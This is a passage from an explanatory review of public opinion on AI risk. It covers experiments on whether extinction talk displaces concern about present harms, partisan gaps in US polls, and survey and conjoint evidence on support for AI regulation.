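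Hoes and Gilardi report that people were most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, even after reading about extinction. Participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents these ratings as evidence that people worry much more about present risks. But rating a risk as less likely isn't the same as worrying about it less, and the likelihood question covered only ten years, so anyone who expects a catastrophe later would give a lower rating.

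### One level of worry, with separate beliefs

On the five-point capability scale, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's immediate harms by 64% as much as their ratings of existential harms in the first experiment, and by 48% as much in the third. This fits the idea that people have both a general level of worry about AI and separate beliefs about particular dangers. If they had only a general level of worry, both ratings should have risen by about the same amount, and if they judged each danger separately, the ratings of immediate harms shouldn't have moved. The support for a mixture is only modest, since the rise for immediate harms in the third experiment didn't survive adjustment.

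Hoes and Gilardi also found that existential and immediate risks belonged to separate factors. This is compatible with the single dominant factor among the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey, because two factors can be strongly correlated and a separate fear of catastrophe is unlikely to show up in a list of mostly present harms.

The results are also consistent with people forming their answers on the spot. Reading five alarming headlines could easily affect their next few answers about jobs or bias without changing their views for long.

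### What a short experiment leaves out

The participants had lived through a year of public argument about extinction before the first experiment began. If that argument had already lowered their concern about present harms, reading five more headlines might not have lowered it further. The reported effects also do not show whether reading about bias and job losses changes fear of extinction.

The ratings also measured beliefs about what AI can do, how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. The finite pool of worry hypothesis is about emotion, and someone can still believe that biased software is harmful after they stop feeling anxious about it.

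A more important gap is that the study did not measure attention. The researchers asked everyone about immediate harms, which reminded people that those harms exist. In the climate studies, attention fell while worry held steady, and a questionnaire like this one would not detect a similar fall. Someone who spends an evening reading about rogue AI may not look up whether her employer's new software discriminates against older workers, though she would still call discrimination serious if a pollster asked.

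Newspapers also have limited space, so a story about extinction can replace one about bias. Comparing the existential group with the control group doesn't test the effect of that replacement, because the control group read nothing. Comparing it with the group that read about immediate harms would be closer to an editor's choice between two stories.

Hoes states the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In the university's account, she says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

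### Why the argument is stronger for institutions

A survey respondent can give every danger the highest score, but institutions have limited room and money. A Senate hearing has only a few seats for witnesses, and money spent on runaway AI research can't also pay for research on biased medical software. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the distraction argument in these terms, as a concern that a focus on existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that fall hardest on marginalised groups.

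Fear of extinction can displace concern about present harms without any change in public opinion. In *Whose Safety?*, a study with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) points to the frameworks in which leading AI developers say what would make them add safeguards. Most have triggers for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. (Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.) A company that follows such a framework must act if its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if the model works badly for Black patients. The frameworks also influence which tests researchers build, and so which harms they measure.

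Critics also object to industry's influence on the AI debate. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. A Scientific American article argues that too much published AI research comes from companies or industry-funded academics, and that policy needs a better scientific basis. These are good reasons to worry about industry influence, but they don't show that talk of extinction caused it. Two of the six hearings were about present concerns, namely journalism and election deepfakes.

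In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the argument that talk about existential risk distracts from present harms into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, more power for technology executives, corporate messages about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral, but their replies can be assessed on their merits.

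Swoboda and colleagues' examples from politics are mixed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, although President Trump later rescinded it. Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, which they consider natural for an international meeting. They also accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

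Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, agree with the critics that the split between AI safety and AI ethics affects which risks governments and companies sideline. But they found that researchers on both sides were concerned about transparency and weak governance. A law that let outsiders inspect AI systems could help with both extinction risk and present harms, so lawmakers would not have to find time for a separate law on each.

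### Counting articles and research papers

Concern about extinction does not seem to have pushed present harms out of opinion articles in Swedish newspapers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, examined 74 such articles about AI, published up to October 2023. Of these, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks and 11 about long-term ones. Both kinds became more common after ChatGPT came out, but articles on short-term risks increased more. None of the 14 articles by politicians focused on long-term risk.

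Ordinary news coverage also gives more space to present harms than to extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the harms in articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles that reported harms, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harms and 31.1% covered malicious use. Only 20.0% covered AI safety and failures, a category that includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control, so the share about extinction must be smaller.

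Research papers give the critics more support. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of these papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. While 78% of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, only 11% of safety papers did, and no safety paper named Black communities.

But the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213. This was faster than the conferences grew, so the share of papers about ethics rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. At the seven general conferences, however, the share had slipped to 4.2% by 2025. Part of the contrast between the two fields comes from the definitions, since Silva's classification normally counted work on social bias as ethics. Little of the growth in safety research came from papers directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt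 mainly with controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Far more were about how models work internally or how to stop them from producing harmful answers.

None of these counts shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT made every AI topic more newsworthy, so even if coverage of bias grew, it might have grown more without that talk. An experiment with people who set agendas would be more informative. Researchers could recruit editors, legislative aides and grant officers, give a random half of them a briefing on extinction to read, and then ask everyone to divide a fixed number of pages, hearings or dollars among a list of problems. The list should include problems unrelated to AI, because any extra money for preventing extinction might come from those rather than from work on bias or job losses.

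## Whether opinion is dividing by party

Surveys in 2026 show little sign of two opposed camps, but party leaders could still create them. If leading Democrats attacked AI and leading Republicans championed it, many voters might follow their party, including some who had never thought much about AI. Political scientists call such signals party cues. AI is a complex issue, and *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises research finding that cues tend to work best on complex issues and on people who know little about politics.

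### How parties tie beliefs together

Cues from politicians can link beliefs that have no logical connection. Suppose Ruth, who usually votes Democratic, has no opinion on data centres or AI weapons. If the politicians she likes attack both, she may come to oppose both, while a Republican neighbour who hears only praise for them may come to support them. A pollster could then predict either person's view of AI weapons from their view of data centres.

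Philip Converse argued in 1964 that ordinary people's political attitudes are less organised than politicians'. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, cite later work suggesting that attitudes become more coherent when parties compete over an issue and leaders keep talking about it. Their results suggest that values don't yet divide people into pro-AI and anti-AI camps. They sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups.

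There is some evidence that parties already influence opinion on AI. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four kinds of AI moderation in the survey, including measures to improve safety and reduce bias. The researchers note that this matches what the parties' leaders say. But people also choose parties that share their values, so the same pattern could appear even if parties had no influence on opinion.

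Experiments can separate the two explanations. Tappin and McKay (2026) note in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of party cues varies dramatically between contexts. They found that clear information about a policy made people rely less on these cues, while urging them to think harder had no measurable effect, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Most polls ask about "regulating AI" without describing a law, so party loyalty could strongly influence the answers.

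Vaccines are a possible precedent for a partisan divide over AI. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports experiments in which misinformation led both Democrats and Republicans to see vaccines as more harmful, but corrections helped only when they came from someone in the person's own party. The paper attributes the partisan gap on vaccines mainly to accumulated messages from party leaders. This conclusion rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because a short experiment can't reproduce years of messages.

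### The size of the gap

Democrats are now more negative about AI than Republicans on most questions, but the gap varies a lot. The table combines results from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and the Public Record, a survey that Anthropic (2026) commissioned.

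| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June to July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
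| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| The government should be involved in AI | Anthropic, November to December 2025 | 79% | 68% | 11 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg, June to July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Worried about AI causing job losses | Anthropic, November to December 2025 | 67% | 62% | 5 |

The larger gaps between the parties are too big to be explained by chance. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, including people who lean towards each party. Its margins of error for the two groups imply that chance could account for a difference of only about six points, far less than the 22-point gap in the table.

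The largest gap comes from The Economist/YouGov (2026), which polled 1,401 registered voters from September 18 to 21. Independents fell between the two parties, with 45% calling the risks "very serious". The table counts only that answer, so its figures depend heavily on how strongly people feel. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report from the same poll that most Americans across the political spectrum take the risks seriously, so many Republicans seem to share the Democrats' concern in a milder form.

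Navigator found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported more regulation of AI. Independents were the least supportive, at 56%, so support doesn't simply rise from right to left. The share of people who were more anxious than hopeful about AI differed more by how often they used it than by party. It was 58% among those who rarely or never used AI and 26% among frequent users, a gap of 32 points, compared with 12 points between the parties.

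For The Public Record, the largest of these surveys, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel. Anthropic reports that people differed mostly in degree and that, on most questions, AI did not heavily divide them by party, region or education. Even on government involvement, the party gap was only three points for national security, the smallest gap among the eight areas the survey covered.

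Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI and used the announcement of the results to promote its own policy proposals, including mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems. Evidence that both parties want government involvement supports those proposals. However, some results were unfavorable to the sponsor. Only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. The survey's date is a bigger problem, because AI became much more prominent in politics in 2026. Navigator found that the share of Americans who placed it among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

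Members of both parties may also agree about a danger but disagree about what to do. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that President Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Labow also found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control of AI, while their views differed more on international competition and environmental harm.

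### Why a gap is not a split

A party gap is a difference between two groups' averages. It can exist without a split, which requires most people in one group to be clearly separate from most people in the other. The answers to Annenberg's question about AI's impact on the country clearly illustrate this.

| | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Equal | Somewhat negative | Very negative | Not sure |
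|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5% | 11% | 35% | 19% | 22% | 8% |
| Republicans | 11% | 11% | 34% | 17% | 19% | 7% |
| Lower of the two | 5% | 11% | 34% | 17% | 19% | 7% |

The bottom row adds up to 93%, which is the overlap between the parties. If about 7% of Republicans changed their answers, the two parties' rows would match. If the parties were equal in size, someone guessing people's party from this answer alone would be right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The parties differ more on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, but even there the overlap is 79%.

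The YouGov result is harder to picture because it covers only one answer. Suppose that worry follows a bell curve of the same width in each party, and that people say "very serious" once their worry passes a certain level. For 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans to pass it, that level must be 0.08 standard deviations below the Democratic average and 0.55 above the Republican one. The averages are therefore about 0.63 standard deviations apart, and the two curves overlap by about 75%. In about a third of random pairings of one Democrat with one Republican, the Republican would be more worried.

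A chart of both parties together would still have a single peak. Two bell curves of equal size and width combine to form two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If the averages were two standard deviations apart and the cutoff for answering "very serious" were halfway between them, 84% of one party and 16% of the other would choose that answer. That gap would be 68 points, compared with the actual gap of 24.

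A country can also be polarised without any party gap, and party breakdowns can't detect this kind of split. If half of each party rated their worry about AI at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 9, Democrats and Republicans would have the same average.

A party gap the size of YouGov's would also produce only a weak correlation between separate beliefs. If two beliefs were unrelated within each party and Democrats scored 0.63 standard deviations higher on both, the beliefs would correlate at only 0.09 across the two parties combined. If the gap were two standard deviations on both, the correlation would be 0.5. The average correlation between worries in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey was close to 0.5, but political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern there, so something other than party must explain the correlation.

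### A gap that changed direction

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the two parties are now about equally concerned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. By 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 but barely changed among conservatives (45% and 44%).

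Party cues could explain part of this. Mills and Curi report that mentions of technology on X by 21 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 nearly quadrupled between the start of 2026 and mid-October. Republicans have received mixed signals. President Trump has embraced the industry, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has called loudly for state regulation. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts by Republican leaders to stop states from regulating AI. If voters follow cues, Democrats should become more worried and Republicans should remain divided, which is roughly what has happened.

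But Democratic voters' concern had been rising since 2021, long before the 2026 surge in messages, so politicians may be following voters as much as leading them. The analysis also counted messages about technology in general, including many mentions of data centres and phone bans in schools. Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that advocates technology regulation.

Some of the change may have more to do with who is president than with AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares opinion in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with opinion in February 2026, under Trump. The share with low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The share with low confidence in AI companies was almost the same in both parties in 2024 (60% of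 Republicans and 59% of Democrats), but by 2026 it was 53% among Republicans and 65% among Democrats. Some Democrats who tell pollsters that AI is dangerous may be thinking of the administration that promotes it.

Voters also haven't settled on which party to trust with AI. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, while *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that independents sided with Democrats. In that month's AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

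### Beliefs about who wins and loses

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues, contains the clearest warning of a coming partisan conflict. They argue that politicians' ability to exploit AI depends on people's causal beliefs, meaning what people think AI will do to workers, wages and prices, and who they think will gain or lose as a result. In November 2023, they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through YouGov, asking, for example, whether AI would complement workers' skills or replace them. They then used latent class analysis to group respondents by their answers.

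*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) names the four resulting groups Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Substituters, who expect AI to replace workers, were more likely to support immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers preferred measures that help workers adapt, such as retraining. The groups also voted differently. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team concluded politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

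That conclusion is plausible, but people can connect their beliefs to policies without party cues. Someone who expects machines to replace workers has an obvious reason to want to tax automation, whichever party they support. The four groups also don't form two camps, and one of them consists of people who are unsure. Even the Skeptics are hard to place, because Magistro describes them as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, while the summary of her new research grant describes them as lacking decisive views.

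The answer depends even more on when people were surveyed. In a late 2023 survey, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, and an experiment in the same survey found Democrats more favourable to AI than to moving jobs abroad. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, called this an emerging partisan divide. Democrats have since become the more worried party, so the 2023 results show that beliefs about AI can line up with party but are a poor guide to which side each party will take.

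Early lawmaking on AI was often bipartisan. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with strong support from both parties, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*. To find out how AI becomes a partisan issue, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict, so they too treat polarisation as developing around an issue rather than being inherent in it.

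### What a forming split would look like

Between the spring and summer Annenberg surveys of 2026, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not widen on questions repeated word for word, which suggests that opinion was not dividing by party. Opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by three points among Democrats and five among Republicans. Both parties seem to have reacted to events in much the same way, though the second survey ended in July, before the midterm campaign peaked.

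If opinion is dividing by party, answers within each party should also become more alike, with fewer people in the middle, and beliefs about separate issues should become more closely related. If people's views of data centres began to predict their views of AI in medicine much better than before, party loyalty could be the reason. Strong partisans would probably change first. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) notes broad agreement among scholars that strong partisans' views already line up much as politicians' views do.

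Scholars disagree about whether the wider public's beliefs change or only line up more closely with party, a process called sorting. For example, an electorate might have 100 worried and 100 unworried voters, with each group evenly divided between the two parties. If the worried Republicans and the unworried Democrats swapped parties, the gap between the parties in the share of voters who are worried would grow from 0 to 100 percentage points without anyone changing their mind about AI. Researchers have to track the same people's party and opinions over time to tell sorting from changes of belief.

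Magistro's new project will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months and compare trends between parties, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If each wave has new respondents, including about 800 from each party, the party gap would have to change by roughly seven points between two waves to be distinguishable from chance. Interviewing the same people each time would make it possible to detect smaller changes. Annenberg has already interviewed most of its respondents twice, so it could check whether those who changed their minds moved towards the rest of their party.

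## How belief structure affects support for safety measures

Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to do more about AI, so party is a poor predictor of support for safety measures. Each of the five views of belief structure suggests a different pattern of support. If people hold one of two opposed pictures of AI, opinion on safety measures should also split in two, and those who see AI as an obedient tool should see little need for them. If people differ only in how worried they are, support for every measure should rise steadily with worry. If they judge AI issue by issue, someone could want strict rules for weapons and none for medical software. If people feel both hope and fear about AI, many should want both AI and rules for it. If people form an opinion only when asked, most will agree to a measure that sounds reasonable, but their support may disappear once the question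 mentions a drawback.

If almost everyone supports a safety measure, we can learn little from it about how people's views of AI affect their support, because hopeful people, fearful people and people with no opinion all give the same answer. We learn more by asking whether hopeful people support the measure less, and how support changes when people have to give something up for it.

### Wanting AI used and wanting it governed

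In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) asked separate questions about using AI and governing it. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults from an online panel and 425 technology workers who were finishing an AI course in an online master's programme. Only about 12% of the workers had jobs directly in AI.

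Participants used five-point scales to rate whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". They rated AI in general first and then specific applications. The technology workers rated all six applications (crime prediction, automated work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised news and recommendations, and autonomous weapons), while each member of the public rated three. Before rating each application, participants read a short description of its possible benefits and dangers.

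Although the technology workers were much keener than the public on using AI (by 1.17 points), the two groups supported government regulation almost equally (a gap of 0.02 points). The technology workers were only 0.28 points keener on careful management.

To see whether individuals showed the same pattern, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together, to the public's answers. Researchers specify which factors they think affect which others, and a computer finds the strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. This model started with personal characteristics, such as age, income and politics, and with four values: individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology. Some of the specified effects on support for using, managing or regulating AI were direct, while others went through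 perceived benefit. A well-paid manager, for example, might support AI because she expects to gain from it or for some unrelated reason, and the model estimates these two effects separately.

Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was much less related to support for managing or regulating it. The table shows how much of the variation in each kind of support the model explained, both in full and with some of the arrows between variables removed.

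| Version of the model | Using AI | Careful management | Government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrows | 47.0% | 23.5% | 20.1% |
| No arrows from values to benefit or support | 46.1% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| No arrows from perceived benefit to support | 77.4% | 22.0% | 19.0% |

Without the arrows from values, the model explained less than half as much of the variation in support for management and regulation, but almost as much of the variation in support for use. Removing the arrows from perceived benefit instead only slightly reduced the variation explained in support for management and regulation. The 77.4% in the last row is probably misleading, because perceived benefit and support for use are so closely related that leaving out the arrow between them inflates the estimates of how well values predict both.

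Some groups' support for using and regulating AI also doesn't fit on a single scale from enthusiasm to worry. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of both its use and government regulation. People with higher incomes expected to benefit more and were more supportive of both.

Older and more conservative people also made exceptions for crime prediction and weapons, where they supported AI more than others did. Among the public as a whole, support for using AI and for governing it varied little across the six applications, though government regulation was somewhat more popular for weapons and crime prediction.

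These results are correlations. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose the direction of the arrows in their model in advance, and they acknowledge that a model with different arrows could fit the data equally well. For example, someone who already likes using AI may say it benefits society because she likes it. The model also includes perceived benefits but not perceived dangers, so the weak link between perceived benefits and support for regulation doesn't show that fear of AI is also weakly linked to that support.

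### Whether to have rules and how strict to make them

The polling company Forsa did ask about fear in a telephone survey for the German government in June 2023, which covered 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each answer depends directly on only a few others. Given some facts about a person, such as their age or their interest in AI, the network gives the probability of each of their other answers.

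According to the network, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. The share was 93.4% among those who thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, 92.2% among those who found them appropriate, and still 72.9% among those who found them too strict.

People who saw AI only as an opportunity wanted legal requirements about as often as people who saw it as a risk. In a separate network for those who called AI a risk, or both a risk and an opportunity, 90.5% wanted legal requirements. Since the overall figure was 90%, support among people who saw only an opportunity must have been about 89%. We would expect a much larger gap if these groups were two opposed camps.

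Fear made more difference to how strict people wanted the rules to be than to whether they wanted rules at all. Among those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 47.8% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough. That fell to 27.9% of those who somewhat agreed and 14.0% of those who somewhat disagreed, then rose to 16.5% of those who strongly disagreed. But the network's percentages imply that about 91% of the most fearful people and 88% of the least fearful wanted legal requirements. This is compatible with a single scale of worry if it takes very little worry to want some rules and much more to want stricter ones.

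Cremaschi and colleagues report that people's view of the EU rules explained 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, more than anything else in the network. That figure seems to be a share of the variation that the network can predict. If so, the percentages above imply that this view accounts for only about 4.5% of all the variation in support. Few people opposed legal requirements, so there was little opposition to explain, and most of it remains unexplained.

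About 77% of people had not heard of the EU's planned rules, but only 8% answered "don't know" when asked whether the rules were too strict or not strict enough. So at least 69% must have judged rules they hadn't heard of before the interview. They may have had a real preference about how strict rules should be in general, and the interviewer may have described the plans, but they must have formed many of these answers on the spot.

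The arrows in this network show statistical dependence, and people answered the survey only once, so these results can't show whether making someone more afraid of losing control over AI would make them want stricter rules.

### A choice between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which features of a regulation make people prefer it. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied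 either nationally or internationally.

Because features were combined at random, if people chose proposals with a given feature more or less often, that feature must be the cause. Aiming a proposal at safety instead of innovation made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. This was roughly four times the effect of having governments write the rules or of making the rules international.

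The 12-point effect averages over all pairs, including the roughly 43% in which both proposals had the same aim and the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57%, the effect must have been about 21 points (12 divided by 0.57), which means that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. People also chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. This tendency suggests that many people chose without a strong preference, but random assignment keeps it from biasing the safety result.

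The preference for safety was about equally strong for the workplace, policing and warfare, which is evidence that people don't judge safety purely issue by issue. Their views on who should write the rules did depend on the issue. They preferred governments to technology firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

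People who saw AI as a risk preferred safety more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment randomised the proposals but not people's views of AI, so this comparison is correlational. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect what they want from regulation.

Before the experiment, people also rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28 out of 7, with country averages ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Agreement was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and those who knew more about it, though these are correlations too. Political ideology and trust in technology firms had no significant association with agreement.

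The experiment didn't include a no-regulation option, so it can't measure opposition to regulating AI. It also made people choose between safety and innovation, though many may have wanted both. When people rated each proposal separately, even the features they liked less averaged above the midpoint, so choosing safety didn't necessarily mean opposing innovation.

### Wanting both in 2026

American polls from September and October 2026 allow a similar comparison. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, so at least three in ten must have considered both highly important.

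The table compares support for measures of different strength.

| View | Survey | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| It is important for the US to establish guardrails for AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 91% |
| Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 86% |
| Keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government | Ortutay and Sanders, September | About 80% |
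| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October | 66% |
| Companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 30% |

Support falls as measures become stricter. In the question about stopping, 30% wanted to stop AI development and another 47% preferred to slow it, so 77% wanted at least a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. We would expect this if people differed in how much caution they wanted, with nearly everyone wanting a little and fewer wanting a lot.

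Most people who are hopeful about AI also support safety measures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 14% did not support independent safety standards. Even if all of that 14% were hopeful, about 59% of the hopeful group (20 of the 34 percentage points) would still support the standards. Navigator found that 57% of people who said they loved AI wanted more regulation of it.

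Frequent users are perhaps the clearest example of people who are hopeful about AI but still want more regulation. More were hopeful than anxious (40% against 26%), yet 62% wanted more regulation, only four points below the figure for all adults. The gap should have been much larger if support for regulation depended mainly on being more afraid than hopeful.

Distrust of companies may explain some of this support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Navigator Research asked people to name up to three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 21% chose AI companies. Someone who doesn't believe in an AI takeover may still want an outsider to check a company's claims. The word "independent" may account for part of the 86% support for safety standards, but these polls can't show how much because none randomly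 varied the wording.

### Why broad support can be shallow

Quinnipiac's question on standards mentioned slower development as a drawback, but people may care more about falling behind other countries. Respondents to a Politico poll the same month were split on slowing down if that would be the result. The 86% therefore shows that most people accept a delay in principle, but not that they would accept every consequence of one.

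People can also support a measure without caring much about it. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the public statement on extinction risk, which ranked AI alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and that 26% disagreed. But according to the summary in its *AI surveys*, 68% would say they worried at most a little in their daily lives about AI's possible harms. Since 59% and 68% add up to 127%, at least 27% of adults must have agreed with the statement while worrying little or not at all, which is nearly half of those who agreed.

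People can reasonably agree with the statement while rarely thinking about the danger, just as most people want a fire brigade but few spend the day worrying about fires. They may prefer to leave the danger to experts, or think that it is serious but distant. However, people who rarely think about a danger are less likely to write to a legislator about it or change their vote because of it. Agreement with the statement is therefore better evidence that the public would tolerate safety measures than that it would demand them.

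Disagreement with the statement can be misleading too. In a follow-up survey of a new sample, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed. A person could give more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
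| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Among people who disagreed with the statement, the most common objection was to ranking AI alongside other dangers, and many specifically rejected the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. Some of them said that AI still needed careful monitoring. At most 17.6% mentioned human control or AI's benefits, whereas we might expect most to describe a useful tool under its makers' control if the public held two opposed pictures of AI. The 26% who disagreed in the first survey therefore probably included a fair number who would support safety standards. However, people gave these reasons after answering, and the statement itself invited the comparison with other dangers.

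Many Americans who want more regulation of AI still rank other issues higher. In Navigator Research's October 2026 survey, 21% put AI among their top five issues, about as many as chose crime or taxes. Far more chose inflation and living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) or health care (41%). In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI. More than two thirds of that group (at least 45% of all adults) must have left AI out of their top five, since only 21% of adults included it.

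The 21% may understate how much AI matters to people, because worries about AI can appear under other headings. Someone who expects AI to take their job might choose "jobs and the economy" instead of "AI". The share who put AI in their top five also rose quickly, from 11% in August to 16% in September. Attention that rises this fast with the news could fall again, even if almost as many people still told pollsters they wanted rules.

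### Similar forecasts, different remedies

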